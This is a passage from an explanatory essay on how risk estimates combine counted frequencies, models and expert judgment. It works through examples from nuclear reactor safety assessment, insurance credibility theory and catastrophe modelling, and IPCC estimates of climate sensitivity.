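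The plant then runs the pump for 15,000 hours without a failure. If the true failure rate is λ, the probability of no failures is e^(−15,000λ). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, which adds 15,000 to the 5,000 in the exponent and changes nothing else. The new mean is 0.5/20,000, or 1 in 40,000 per hour. One failure during that time would have raised the shape to 1.5 and made the mean about 1 in 13,000 per hour.

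As with the earlier pump that ran for ten years, the record alone gives a failure rate of zero. If an analyst entered that rate in a fault tree, every accident that requires this pump to fail would have a probability of zero. This is a practical reason for blending, and it applies most strongly to the most reliable equipment, which has the fewest failures to count.

But the answer also depends on how firmly the analyst holds the prior. A colleague might use a shape of 5 and a time of 50,000 hours, which keeps the same mean but gives it ten times the weight. After the same 15,000 hours without a failure, the colleague's estimate is 5/65,000, or about 1 in 13,000, three times as high as the analyst's.

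### Two pumps and a shared cause

For equipment that stands idle until an emergency, analysts usually use the probability that it fails when needed. Suppose a plant has two standby pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. In the fault tree, cooling fails only if both pumps fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

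Now suppose that 5 percent of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. The tree needs a second branch for the shared cause, with a probability of 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. The original branch still contributes a little less than one in a million. Each pump is as reliable as before, but cooling is now about fifty times more likely to fail.

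A third pump would not help much. If the failures were independent, it would cut the probability to one in a billion, but if the shared cause disables all three pumps, the probability stays at about 1 in 20,000. An analyst who keeps multiplying failure probabilities as if they were independent can easily reach figures like the 10⁻¹⁶ of the 1960s.

This difference carries through to the estimate of core damage. Suppose the plant needs these pumps once every ten years, and when both fail, the operators miss the remaining way to cool the core one time in ten. This sequence would then damage the core about once in two million years, compared with once in 100 million years if the pumps failed independently. An analyst adds up many such sequences to get the total for the plant. In this sequence, the figure for how often the plant needs the pumps could come from plant reports and the operators'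 error rate from judgment, while the figure for the pumps failing depends mostly on the 5 percent.

Fractions like that 5 percent come from engineers reading failure reports. For WASH-1400, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission went through the 303 failures from 1972 and classed about 10 percent as "common mode", meaning they had a shared cause. In one case, all four sensors meant to detect dangerously low water were out of adjustment, and the same person had calibrated them all. In another, dust had made two valves stick. Many reports gave too little information to identify the cause, and the analysts used judgment when a failure fitted more than one category. They treated the 10 percent as an order-of-magnitude estimate and used it to check how the study had modeled shared causes.

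The NRC now has a database of common-cause failures, which Idaho National Laboratory maintains. According to *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014), an event qualifies if two or more components failed or deteriorated close together in time because of a single shared cause. Components that had not been called on also count if they had a defect that would have made them fail. One engineer codes each report and a second checks it.

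The resulting fraction is a frequency estimate, but engineers decide which failures count as shared. Suppose they find 200 pump failures and class 10 as shared, which gives 5 percent. If they also included five borderline cases, the fraction would be 7.5 percent and the two pumps would fail together about once in 13,000 demands. If they instead left out five of the original ten, the pumps would fail together about once in 39,000 demands.

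### What the Lewis review accepted

WASH-1400 drew heavy criticism, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven outside experts to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the combination of fault trees and event trees sound. They wanted the NRC to use it more widely, provided that analysts had either adequate data or enough expertise "to insert credible subjective probabilities into the calculations".

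The reviewers thought less of the study's results. They could not tell whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because they had no way to weigh its errors against each other. The study had probably raised the estimate by giving operators no credit for improvising, as the staff at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during an accident, and lowered it by missing some accidents and underestimating shared causes of failure. The reviewers were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much. They blamed the understatement on thin data, the difficulty of quantifying shared causes, and some of the statistical methods.

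Lewis and colleagues advised the NRC that it should generally not use the method to calculate absolute probabilities for subsystems unless it had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty. An analyst could still use the method to calculate a bound, or when nothing better was available if the results were properly qualified. Fault trees were also useful without good data, because they show which combinations of failures lead to an accident. In such cases the reviewers wanted analysts to state the limits of what they knew and not feel pressed to quantify what they couldn't.

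Operating experience alone sets an upper limit on how often cores melt, much as the record of the 1960s did. In a footnote, Frank von Hippel also doubted that anyone could use fault trees to show with high confidence that the true frequency was well below that limit. This objection is more basic, because the main reason to model rare accidents is to show that they are less frequent than the record alone can establish.

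Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Lewis and his fellow reviewers discouraged bare numbers when the evidence was thin. But the reviewers asked whether the evidence was adequate for the purpose, and they did not disqualify a probability just because it came from judgment.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of WASH-1400 and warned against using absolute risk figures uncritically. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant, which its operators made worse. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk. The NRC credits the accident with rescuing the method, because the commissions that investigated it called for more risk assessment. The accident supported the study's findings about which failures mattered, but a single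 meltdown was weak evidence about the figure of 1 in 20,000.

### Frequency as the unknown, probability as the belief

When analysts present a probability, someone usually asks how confident they are in it. Kaplan and Garrick thought there was a sensible question behind this, even though it sounds circular if a probability already expresses confidence. They thought people could answer it once they stopped using the word "probability" for two different ideas.

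They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including hypothetical ones. The frequency of a pump failure is how often it would happen if the plant ran for millions of years. They use "probability" for a degree of belief, which they measure by comparison with a blind draw from a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident that it will win as that the draw will produce a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

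Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the difference with a coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number. The share of heads in the next 10,000 tosses is not yet known, so a curve describes how strongly the speaker believes in each possible share. For an ordinary coin, the curve is a narrow peak around one-half. For a coin that has either two heads or two tails, it has one spike at zero and another at one. The probability of heads on the next toss is one-half in both cases, so that number alone doesn't distinguish the two coins.

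They call this curve the "probability of frequency". For the cooling pump, it is the updated gamma distribution, with a mean of 1 failure in 40,000 hours. The middle 90 percent of the curve runs from about 1 failure in 10 million hours to 1 in 10,000, so an analyst can now say they are 95 percent sure that the rate is below roughly 1 in 10,000. This approach also resolves the ambiguity in the WASH-1400 ranges, since one curve can describe how plants differ and another what the analyst believes about a particular plant.

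Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" to mean the unknown quantity that the analyst is trying to find, whereas a "frequency estimate" is one way of finding it. The curve for the pump represents the analyst's belief about a frequency, based on other plants' records, engineering knowledge and 15,000 hours of operation. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from belief in concept but combine them in the result. A reader who sees only the final curve cannot tell how much of its width comes from sparse records and how much from a cautious engineer.

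They did not think this made the result arbitrary. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they held that two rational people with the same information must arrive at the same probabilities. On that view, the two analysts who gave the pump's prior different weights must have known different things, or one of them reasoned badly. This may be right in principle, but it is hard to check whether two engineers have the same information, because much of what an engineer knows is experience that nobody has written down.

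Kaplan and Garrick apply the same reasoning to accidents that nobody has thought of. They add a category of "other" scenarios to the list and count the fact that none has happened so far as evidence, like the pump's 15,000 hours without a failure. The calculation is just as easy, but the pump's prior could draw on the records of similar pumps, and no such records exist for these accidents. Their prior has to be mostly judgment, and it largely determines the answer if the reactors have not run for long.

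George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer whom Kaplan and Garrick thank for many discussions, went further and argued in 1990 that every probability in a safety assessment is a degree of belief. He had already defended a subjectivist view of risk assessment in 1978. Counts, experiments and expert opinions are all evidence that should change the belief. On this view, a "frequency probability" and a "judgment probability" are the same kind of probability, although an analyst can still say which evidence supports each one. Apostolakis could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's division as a list of kinds of evidence, but it would give him no reason to keep the resulting numbers separate.

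### Expert panels

NUREG-1150 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1990) assessed five American plants, partly to quantify the uncertainty in the estimates, in response to the main criticism of WASH-1400. The analysts lacked adequate experiments and complete calculations for some of the most important questions, so they put these to panels of experts. One was how much pressure the containment around a reactor could take before it burst, since nobody had tested a full-size containment to destruction.

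In *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, a 1992 volume of the supporting documents, Breeding, Harper and colleagues described a panel on structures whose ten experts considered eight questions between them. The staff trained the experts to state probabilities, presented the issues and gave them time to prepare their own analyses. The staff then interviewed the experts, wrote up each one's answer and reasoning, and sent the write-up back for review. Each answer was a distribution, such as the chance that a containment would fail at each of a series of pressures.

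The organizers wanted experts with a range of viewpoints and no stake in the findings, but admitted they could not meet every criterion. Three of the ten experts worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which directed most of the assessments. Several had designed or tested containments, and one had helped analyze and test a one-sixth-scale model. A probability from such an expert is a judgment estimate in form, but much of its support comes from calculation and experiment.

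For each question, Breeding and colleagues printed the combined distribution and each expert's own, identified by letter instead of name, so readers can see how much the experts disagreed. This clearly records judgment as a separate input, in much more detail than WASH-1400 did. But the risk calculation needed a single distribution for each question. For the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the staff averaged the experts' answers, so one high answer could raise the result, as with the footbridge. The calculation then used the average in the event tree like any other input.

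### Combining the sources today

The NRC endorsed wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in a 1995 policy statement. By 2014, when St. Germain described the system, the agency had risk models for every commercial nuclear plant in the country. Idaho National Laboratory supplied data for the models from the plants' own reports and from an industry database covering more than a million devices. Engineers there coded the relevant failures and calculated industry averages for how often things go wrong and how often components fail. The laboratory also provided software for estimating rates at individual plants.

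For their 1975 study, Rasmussen's analysts had one usable year of reactor data and filled the gaps with military and industrial records and their own experience. Analysts can now count failures from decades of reactor operation, so judgment matters less for a common pump or valve. It still matters for rare failures with a shared cause, and for what happens after a core has begun to melt.

Dutch government guidance also combines the sources, as American regulators do. *Methods for determining and processing probabilities* (Schüller, Brinkman and colleagues, 1997), a Dutch government manual for work with hazardous substances, covers general failure data, a plant's own data, expert opinion and Bayesian updating in a single chapter on data analysis.

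According to Bartel, the NRC combines quantitative probabilities with qualitative engineering judgment when it makes decisions. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, similarly argued that risk assessment and traditional safety methods complement each other, and that peer review is essential. Judgment is thus used twice, first to help set the inputs to the calculation and again when the regulator decides how much weight to give the result.

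## How do insurers price losses that their own records cannot show?

Narayanan and Kapoor use car insurance as their example of a frequency estimate. It is a natural choice because a large motor insurer has thousands of accidents to count every year, while nuclear engineers have few. But insurers did business for centuries before they used statistics, and they still sell cover against disasters that barely appear in their records.

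### Prices before statistics

The historian Lorraine Daston (1988), in *La domesticacion del riesgo*, found that mathematics had almost no influence on insurers until the end of the eighteenth century. A sixteenth-century underwriter insuring a voyage considered the cargo, the season, the route, the state of the ship, the captain's skill and the latest news of storms and pirates. Daston does not think this was unreasonable, because war, piracy and plague could make past losses a poor guide to future ones.

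Life insurers had less excuse for ignoring statistics, because in 1693 Edmund Halley published a table of deaths by age in the city of Breslau, from which they could in principle have calculated fair premiums. Decades later, the Royal Exchange and London Assurance offices still charged £5 a year for every £100 of life cover, whatever the customer's age. They raised the price to £15 for a voyage beyond the Cape of Good Hope. Fire offices charged more for wooden buildings than for brick ones, and much more for pastry cooks, but they apparently never collected statistics on fires.

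Daston blames the law as well as habit. Lawyers defended insurance as an exchange of something certain for something uncertain, so an exact calculation could seem to remove the risk that made the contract legitimate. Many customers were also gambling on the lives of strangers and had little interest in the odds. Bellhouse's (2017) plainer explanation is that the early mathematicians wanted to value property contracts that depended on how long someone lived, and were not writing for insurers.

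The Equitable Society, which opened in London in 1762, was the first company to succeed with life premiums calculated from a mortality table. Its premiums were much too high, although the Privy Council had twice refused it a royal charter, complaining that they were too low and that its calculations were untested speculation. The society used the table with the shortest life expectancies, assumed that its money would earn only 3 percent, accepted only healthy customers, and added 6 percent to every premium. The directors interviewed applicants themselves and, at their discretion, charged an extra 11 to 22 percent for special risks. In 1775 the society's actuary, William Morgan, calculated that 60 percent of its funds were surplus.

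Some of this caution was unrelated to estimating probabilities, since an insurer might add 6 percent as a safety margin even if it knew its customers' death rates exactly. But the society chose a reference class when it chose one mortality table over another, and the surcharges were based on opinions about particular people. Its premiums therefore depended on judgment as well as counting, like the fire premiums that Knight described in 1921.

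### One client against a class

Insurers later developed credibility theory, a formal rule for combining a client's own record with those of similar clients. According to Venter, actuaries had been adding related data to their estimates since at least the early 1900s, sometimes "in a fairly ad hoc manner".

Albert Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), explained the problem for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work. Without other information, a machine shop should pay the average rate for machine shops. But its own accident record usually implies a different rate, and if the shop is large, that record may be the better guide. The problem does not arise in ordinary life insurance, because a living customer has no past claims to compare with the average for similar customers.

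Credibility theory sets the premium at Z times the client's own average cost plus (1 − Z) times the class rate. The weight Z, called the credibility of the client's record, is n/(n + k). In the simplest version, n is the number of years on record, and the constant k is the number of years needed for the client's record to get half the weight.

Suppose a machine shop has cost its insurer an average of $800 a year for three years, the class rate is $500, and k is 7. Z is then 3/(3 + 7), or 0.3, and the premium is 0.3 × $800 + 0.7 × $500 = $590. If the average were still $800 after seven years, Z would be 0.5 and the premium $650. If k were 2, the premium would be $680 after three years.

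### Where k comes from

Whitney knew that the weight should depend on how much the danger varies from shop to shop. If all machine shops are about equally dangerous, one with a bad record has probably been unlucky and should pay roughly the class rate. If they differ a great deal, a shop with a bad record probably is more dangerous.

Whitney's formula, before he simplified it, set k equal to P(1 − P)/σ², where P is the accident rate for the class and σ² is the variance of the true rates among the firms in it. But he thought measuring σ² for every class was out of the question. The committee whose work he was describing tried several assumptions about σ² and judged the results partly by whether they looked right to underwriters.

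The committee settled on a formula in which Z is the number of accidents expected at the class rate, divided by that number plus a constant, K. Whitney wrote that K "must be determined by judgment". A firm with 12 expected accidents would get a Z of 0.3 if the committee set K at 28, and 0.5 if it set K at 12. Actuaries had also used judgment in setting some class rates, because many classes had too little experience.

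The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann derived the formula n/(n + k) in his 1967 paper *Experience Rating and Credibility* without assuming any particular distribution of risks. In the formula, k is the average variance of a client's results from year to year, divided by the variance between clients' long-run averages. If a typical machine shop's annual cost has a variance of 70,000 (a standard deviation of about $265) and the shops' long-run averages have a variance of 10,000 (a standard deviation of $100), then k is 7, as in the first example. If the shops differed more, with a variance of 35,000 between their long-run averages, k would be 2.

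An insurer can estimate both variances from the claims of many shops over several years, so Bühlmann's k, unlike Whitney's, does not have to be a matter of judgment. Bühlmann only defined k and noted that nobody had yet worked on estimating the variances directly, but actuaries have since done so. The consulting firm Milliman (2011) described the model that Bühlmann published with Straub in 1970 as the most widely used in insurance practice.

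An actuary still has to use judgment to decide which shops belong in the class and how many years of data to include. Bühlmann's formula assumes that a client's underlying risk stays the same from year to year, which may be wrong for a shop that has just replaced its machines.

The nuclear analyst's calculation for the cooling pump has the same form. The prior had the weight of 5,000 hours of operation, so k was 5,000 and the plant's 15,000 hours without a failure got a Z of 0.75. Three-quarters of zero plus one-quarter of 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 40,000, the same answer as before. The colleague who held the prior more firmly was using a k of 50,000. An insurer with records from 2,000 machine shops can measure how much the shops differ, while an engineer with records from only a few similar pumps has to rely more on opinion.

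So credibility theory can combine two counts, with little judgment beyond the choice of what to count. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of insurance. It also makes the choice of reference class less arbitrary, because the insurer can use a narrow class without ignoring the wider one. In the earlier car-insurance example, the estimate was 6 percent from the whole city, 7.2 percent from 1,000 owners of the same make of car and 12.5 percent from the eight closest matches. Suppose the true rates of such groups typically differ from the city's by 1.2 percentage points. Whitney's unsimplified formula then gives a k of about 392 drivers. The 1,000 owners get a Z of 0.72, which makes the estimate 6.9 percent. The eight drivers get a Z of only 0.02, which makes it 6.1 percent instead of 12.5.

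### Where counting is enough

With enough data, the value of k hardly matters. An insurer with a million similar drivers would give their record a Z of more than 0.999 whether k was 392 or 784. If 6 percent of the drivers had accidents, the standard error of that rate would be about 0.02 percentage points. Whitney likewise thought an insurer could safely charge a very large firm a rate based almost wholly on the firm's own record. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about large motor portfolios, provided driving conditions do not change too quickly.

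Swiss insurers used a count of accidents to adjust each driver's premium. *Experience rating and credibility* (Bühlmann, 1969) describes a 1963 tariff under which a new car owner started at grade 9 of 22, rose three grades for each accident and fell one for each year without an accident. A driver with one accident every four years would therefore stay within four neighboring grades. Insurers did not have to judge whether a driver was careful, but someone had to decide that each accident should add three grades.

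The case is at least as strong for life insurance. Actuaries told Daston that only death rates are regular enough to set premiums reliably. The Swiss tariff suggests that they were too pessimistic about other kinds of insurance, but they were in a good position to know about life insurance.

Most deaths and car accidents also happen independently of one another. Whitney's theory assumed this independence and excluded catastrophes. In practice, his committee left out the part of a catastrophic loss above a certain amount.

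### Hurricane Andrew

A hurricane can damage thousands of houses on the same day. Houses along one coast all go through the same hurricane season, so an insurer with a million policies there does not get a million independent observations of hurricane damage each year.

Suppose a severe hurricane hits a town once a century on average. The chance that 30 years of claims include no such storm is 0.99 to the 30th power, or about 74 percent. An insurer that based its premiums on those claims would charge nothing for severe hurricanes. If the record did include one, the insurer would estimate a rate of one in 30 years, more than three times the true rate. Old claims also come from the houses that stood at the time, so they provide little information about losses in a neighborhood built since.

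Hurricane Andrew in Florida in 1992 and the earthquake in Northridge, California, in 1994 led actuaries to recognize the "severe inadequacy" of traditional methods, which relied on past losses, according to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Catastrophe Modeling (for All Practice Areas)* (2021), a professional standard for American actuaries. Actuaries already used computer simulations to estimate the largest loss an insurer was likely to face, and after the disasters many also used them to set premiums, which few had done before.

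### One house in a hurricane model

The modeling company Verisk describes catastrophe models as computer programs that represent the physical characteristics of disasters mathematically (*About Catastrophe Models*). A hurricane model typically simulates storms, works out the wind at each building, converts the wind into damage and calculates what the insurer pays.

To simulate storms, modelers count how often hurricanes have reached each stretch of coast and collect figures on the storms' strength, size, speed and direction. They fit probability distributions to these figures and use them to generate random storms, perhaps enough for 10,000 years. The number of past landfalls is a count, although somebody had to reconstruct the strength of the older storms from sparse reports. The simulated storms are calculated, and some are stronger than any on record. Judgment has the most influence on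 the worst storms, because how strong they can get depends partly on which distribution the modelers choose and on whether they think the climate has changed too much for old records to be a good guide.

The wind step is mostly physics. The model calculates the wind speed at each address from the air pressure at the storm's center, the storm's size and its path, and it reduces the speed over land to allow for friction. Modelers can check the results against measurements from past hurricanes, but they still have to judge how much a suburb slows the wind compared with an open field.

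For each type of building, the model has a curve that gives the share of the building's value lost at each wind speed. If that share is 20 percent at 130 miles an hour, a storm with winds of that speed would do $80,000 of damage to a house that would cost $400,000 to rebuild. For common houses in moderate winds, modelers can fit the curve to past claims. Few houses have been hit by the strongest winds, so for those speeds modelers rely more on structural calculations, tests of roofs and windows, and engineers' opinions.

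The homeowner pays the first $8,000 of the damage under the policy, so the insurer pays $72,000. This last step is simple arithmetic if the insurer has accurate records of the house and the policy. But a modeler may also have to judge how much builders will raise their prices when thousands of roofs need repair at once.

If 100 such storms hit the house in 10,000 simulated years, these payments average $720 a year. Another engineer might think the house would lose 25 percent of its value instead of 20. The insurer's payment would then be $92,000, and the annual average $920. The average rises 28 percent, slightly more than the damage does, because the homeowner still pays only $8,000. To settle this disagreement, the engineers would need claims from similar houses in similar winds, not a longer record of hurricanes.

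Like the estimates of reactor accidents, the $720 combines a count, a calculation and an opinion, in this case of landfalls, wind speeds and roofs respectively. It is still better than an average of 30 years of claims, which would be zero if no severe storm had struck and $2,400 if one had.

The Actuarial Standards Board requires actuaries to validate a model's output and suggests comparing it with past losses or other models' results. Past losses are a weak check for rare storms. A 30-year record has a 74 percent chance of containing no severe hurricane if such storms come once a century, and an 86 percent chance if they come once every two centuries. A record without one is therefore only slight evidence for the lower rate. Comparing models can reveal more, but two models may agree because their builders used the same storm records or held the same opinions.

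### Terrorism and cyberattacks

Verisk also models terrorism and cyberattacks. For a truck bomb, engineers can calculate the blast, and insurers can calculate the payments as they do for a hurricane. Estimating how often such attacks will happen is much harder. A modeler can count past attacks, but terrorists choose their targets and may switch to another building if the first gets better guards. The modeler therefore has to judge what attackers want and how they will respond to defenses. If the modeler overestimates the frequency of attacks tenfold, the estimated annual loss will also be ten times too high, however good the blast calculation is.

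Insurers that cover cyberattacks may have records of many claims and still miss the largest possible loss. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a successful attack in a year. If the attacks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and between 5 and 15 in more than nine years out of ten.

But suppose all the companies use the same software, and there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that a flaw in it lets attackers into every one of them. If each company's separate risk is 0.9 percent, the average is still about ten claims a year, but about one year in a thousand brings 1,000 claims. A 20-year record would have a 98 percent chance of containing no such year. As with the two pumps, the chance of a shared cause matters most, but the insurer could learn almost nothing about that chance from its own claims. It would have to examine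 which companies depend on the same software, then calculate or judge how likely a serious flaw is.

### What actuaries have to disclose

American actuaries have standards for credibility and for catastrophe models, and neither requires them to avoid judgment. *The Life of an ASOP*, an article in the magazine The Actuary, explains that these standards never replace professional judgment and that disclosure is central to showing compliance.

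Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (2013), actuaries use professional judgment to choose a method and to decide which other data are similar enough to combine with a client's record. They do not always need a formula and may decide for themselves whether the record deserves full, partial or no weight, so the machine shop's Z could be an opinion. The actuary should disclose the method, and any material change in it, whenever that is appropriate "in the actuary's professional judgment".

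The rules on catastrophe models are more specific, mainly because actuaries usually rely on models that other specialists built. In 2000, the Board titled the first version of the standard *Using Models Outside the Actuary's Area of Expertise*. Australia's Actuaries Institute similarly observed in *The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2015) that most actuaries are not experts in these models and need to rely on others' work.

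Under the 2021 American standard, an actuary should, as appropriate, identify the model in the report and explain its purpose, how they validated it and how far they relied on experts. The actuary should also describe the model's inputs and any adjustments to its results, and has to consider known disagreements among experts that could matter.

These rules would help a reader check the $720 estimate for the house, but they might not reveal that the 20 percent damage figure was an engineer's opinion. The figure is part of the model, so it is neither information that the actuary entered nor an adjustment to the results. The standard also does not require actuaries to disclose confidential information. It defines assumptions to include both values derived from data and possibilities based on professional judgment, and it defines data to include the output of other models. An actuary could follow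 the standard without sorting the inputs into frequency, model and judgment estimates.

European rules deal with judgment more directly. Solvency II, the European Union's insurance regulations, lets insurers calculate their required capital with their own models if supervisors approve. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issues guidelines on applying these rules, and a consultation draft of its *Guidelines on the Use of Internal Models* had a chapter on assumption setting and expert judgment.

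According to Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, EIOPA proposed in 2026 to delete about 83 of its 294 guidelines, and the revised set takes effect on 30 January 2027. The Actuarial Association of Europe, in its response to the *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), objected to deleting four of the guidelines on internal models, which concern matters such as cooperation between supervisors. EIOPA had argued that some guidelines are unnecessary because supervisors already follow them. The Association replied that supervisors may follow these practices because the guidelines exist, and could gradually stop as staff change.

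Separate guidelines cover the money that insurers set aside for future claims. In an earlier response, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2021) quoted a draft of one that would have insurers show how uncertain their assumptions are and how much that uncertainty changes the final results. For the house, the insurer would report an estimate of $720 if the damage is 20 percent and $920 if it is 25 percent. Insurers would also need a documented way for the providers and users of important expert judgments to give each other feedback. The Association asked EIOPA where insurers should report the uncertainty and who counted as a user.

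## How do climate assessments turn data, models and judgment into one range?

EIOPA's draft would have had insurers show how far an uncertain assumption could move a result. Climate scientists have worked under similar guidance for much longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has given its authors notes on how to describe uncertainty since its third assessment, published in 2001.

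### Likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, one of which, likelihood, expresses probability in words. "Likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent. If the IPCC calls a range likely, there may be a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it.

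Confidence is a five-level rating, from very low to very high, of how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Authors are not supposed to read it as a probability. Suppose two people each give a football team a 50 percent chance of winning, one after years of studying it and the other because they have never heard of it. The probabilities are the same, but only the first person has grounds for much confidence. Under the IPCC's scheme, the second person should not give a probability, because Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

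Authors may base a likelihood on statistics, models, elicitation of expert views or other quantitative analyses. Frequency, model and judgment estimates therefore share one scale, and a reader cannot tell from the word "likely" which kind is behind it. To find out, the reader has to turn to what the guidance calls a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and how the authors weighed it. Likelihoods had mixed sources before 2010 too. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), those in the fourth assessment came from expert judgment together with statistical analysis of observations or model results.

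Under the guidance, whether authors may give a probability depends on how good the evidence is. They should state the likelihood of an event only when confidence is high or very high. If the processes involved are poorly understood, they should describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. The Lewis review took much the same position on reactors in 1978. Mastrandrea and colleagues also worried that authors who discuss a judgment as a group tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. They suggested that each author write down an estimate before the group talks.

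Authors have not always followed the scheme closely. *Confident, likely, or both* analyses three special reports that the IPCC published after its fifth assessment. It notes complaints that authors had applied the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were still unclear. The 2010 guidance was still the latest at that time. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of its seventh assessment's physical science volume for August to October 2026, but it is unclear whether the volume's authors have newer guidance.

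### Three lines of evidence for one number

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that would follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Nobody can estimate it by counting cases, because there is no set of similar planets on which carbon dioxide has doubled. In 1979 an American committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney proposed a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C without giving a probability. The IPCC's fifth assessment gave the same range in 2013 but called it likely.

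Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, tried to narrow the range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. They start from an energy balance. Doubled carbon dioxide traps roughly 3.9 watts per square meter, and the Earth warms until it sends that much more heat back to space. If it sheds an extra 1.3 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, the sensitivity is 3.9/1.3, or 3°C. If it sheds only 0.65 watts, the sensitivity is 6°C. The heat shed per degree is hard to determine because clouds, water vapor and ice all change as the Earth warms.

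The first line of evidence comes from studying these processes one at a time, with satellites and detailed simulations of clouds, and adding up their effects. The second is the instrumental record, which shows how much the Earth has warmed since the nineteenth century. To use it, scientists also have to estimate how much further warming air pollution has prevented by reflecting sunlight. The third comes from past climates, mainly the coldest part of the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago.

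Sherwood and colleagues combined the three with Bayes' rule. They needed the probability of each line of evidence under every possible sensitivity, which statisticians call a likelihood (the IPCC uses the word differently). They then multiplied the likelihoods together.

A rough calculation for a sensitivity of 6°C shows why combining the lines of evidence narrows the range. Each sensitivity gets a score on each line of evidence, with 1 for the best fit. Sherwood and colleagues approximate the process evidence and the instrumental record with bell curves, which give 6°C scores of about 0.34 and 0.75. They put its score on the ice-age evidence at about 0.35. None of these scores alone would rule out 6°C, but their product is only 0.09. A sensitivity of 3°C scores close to 1 on all three, so the evidence as a whole supports it about ten times as strongly as 6°C.

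The full calculation gave a median of 3.1°C, a 66 percent range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90 percent range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. The 66 percent range is less than half as wide as the one from 2013, and almost all of the improvement is at the low end.

As with the two standby pumps, multiplying is valid only if the lines of evidence can go wrong independently. Sherwood and colleagues compare it to measuring a temperature twice, where a second reading from the same thermometer adds nothing if the thermometer is off. Cooke and Wielicki (2018), in *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, likewise warned that simple rules for combining evidence on this question easily mislead people.

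Sherwood and colleagues found one error that could bias two lines of evidence in the same direction. Parts of the Pacific have warmed in a pattern that climate models do not fully reproduce. If the pattern is a lasting response to carbon dioxide and not a temporary fluctuation, sensitivity estimates from both the process evidence and the instrumental record would be too high. In a simplified test using only those two lines, allowing for this shared error widened the 90 percent range from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. They judged the effect small enough to treat all three lines as independent.

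### What the prior does

Bayes' rule also needs a prior. Sherwood and colleagues started by treating all strengths of each feedback, such as the effect of clouds, as equally probable. This makes high sensitivities improbable from the outset. Reducing the heat that the Earth sheds per degree from 1.3 to 1.2 watts raises the sensitivity only from 3.0 to 3.25°C, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 watts raises it from 7.8 to 9.75°C. The same amount of prior probability is therefore spread over a wider range at high sensitivities, so each degree gets less.

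They also tried making every sensitivity up to 20°C about equally probable, a prior that sounds just as neutral. It raised the top of the 90 percent range by one degree. They preferred the first prior because the second requires the feedbacks to offset one another. Someone who used the second and then learned that melting ice amplifies warming more than expected would have to revise their estimate of how clouds affect warming, even without new observations of clouds.

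Dropping each line of evidence in turn gave further ranges.

| Calculation | 66 percent range (°C) | 90 percent range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Every sensitivity equally probable at first | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| No process evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| No instrumental record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| No past climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| No process evidence, every sensitivity equally probable at first | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

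The low end of the range hardly changes with the prior, so a reader can be fairly sure that the sensitivity is at least 2°C. The high end is less certain. The chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C is 7 percent in the main calculation, but up to 18 percent in the alternatives that Sherwood and colleagues considered plausible. The prior matters more at the high end because the data there are weaker, as they were for the cooling pump.

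### Where the authors' judgment entered

Besides choosing the prior, Sherwood and colleagues used expert judgment to turn the available evidence into a starting distribution for most other uncertain quantities, such as the amount of sunlight that pollution reflects. They left out evidence from a very hot period 56 million years ago because they thought it too uncertain. They also left out "emergent constraints", statistical relationships across climate models between something observable today and each model's sensitivity, partly because they doubted that this evidence was independent of the rest.

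Some of the judgments can be quantified. The sensitivity they calculated describes the first 150 years of warming, and in long simulations the final warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was on average 6 percent higher. To set the uncertainty in this ratio, they started with the spread among the models and widened it by about half, to 20 percent either way, because they did not trust the models to cover every possibility.

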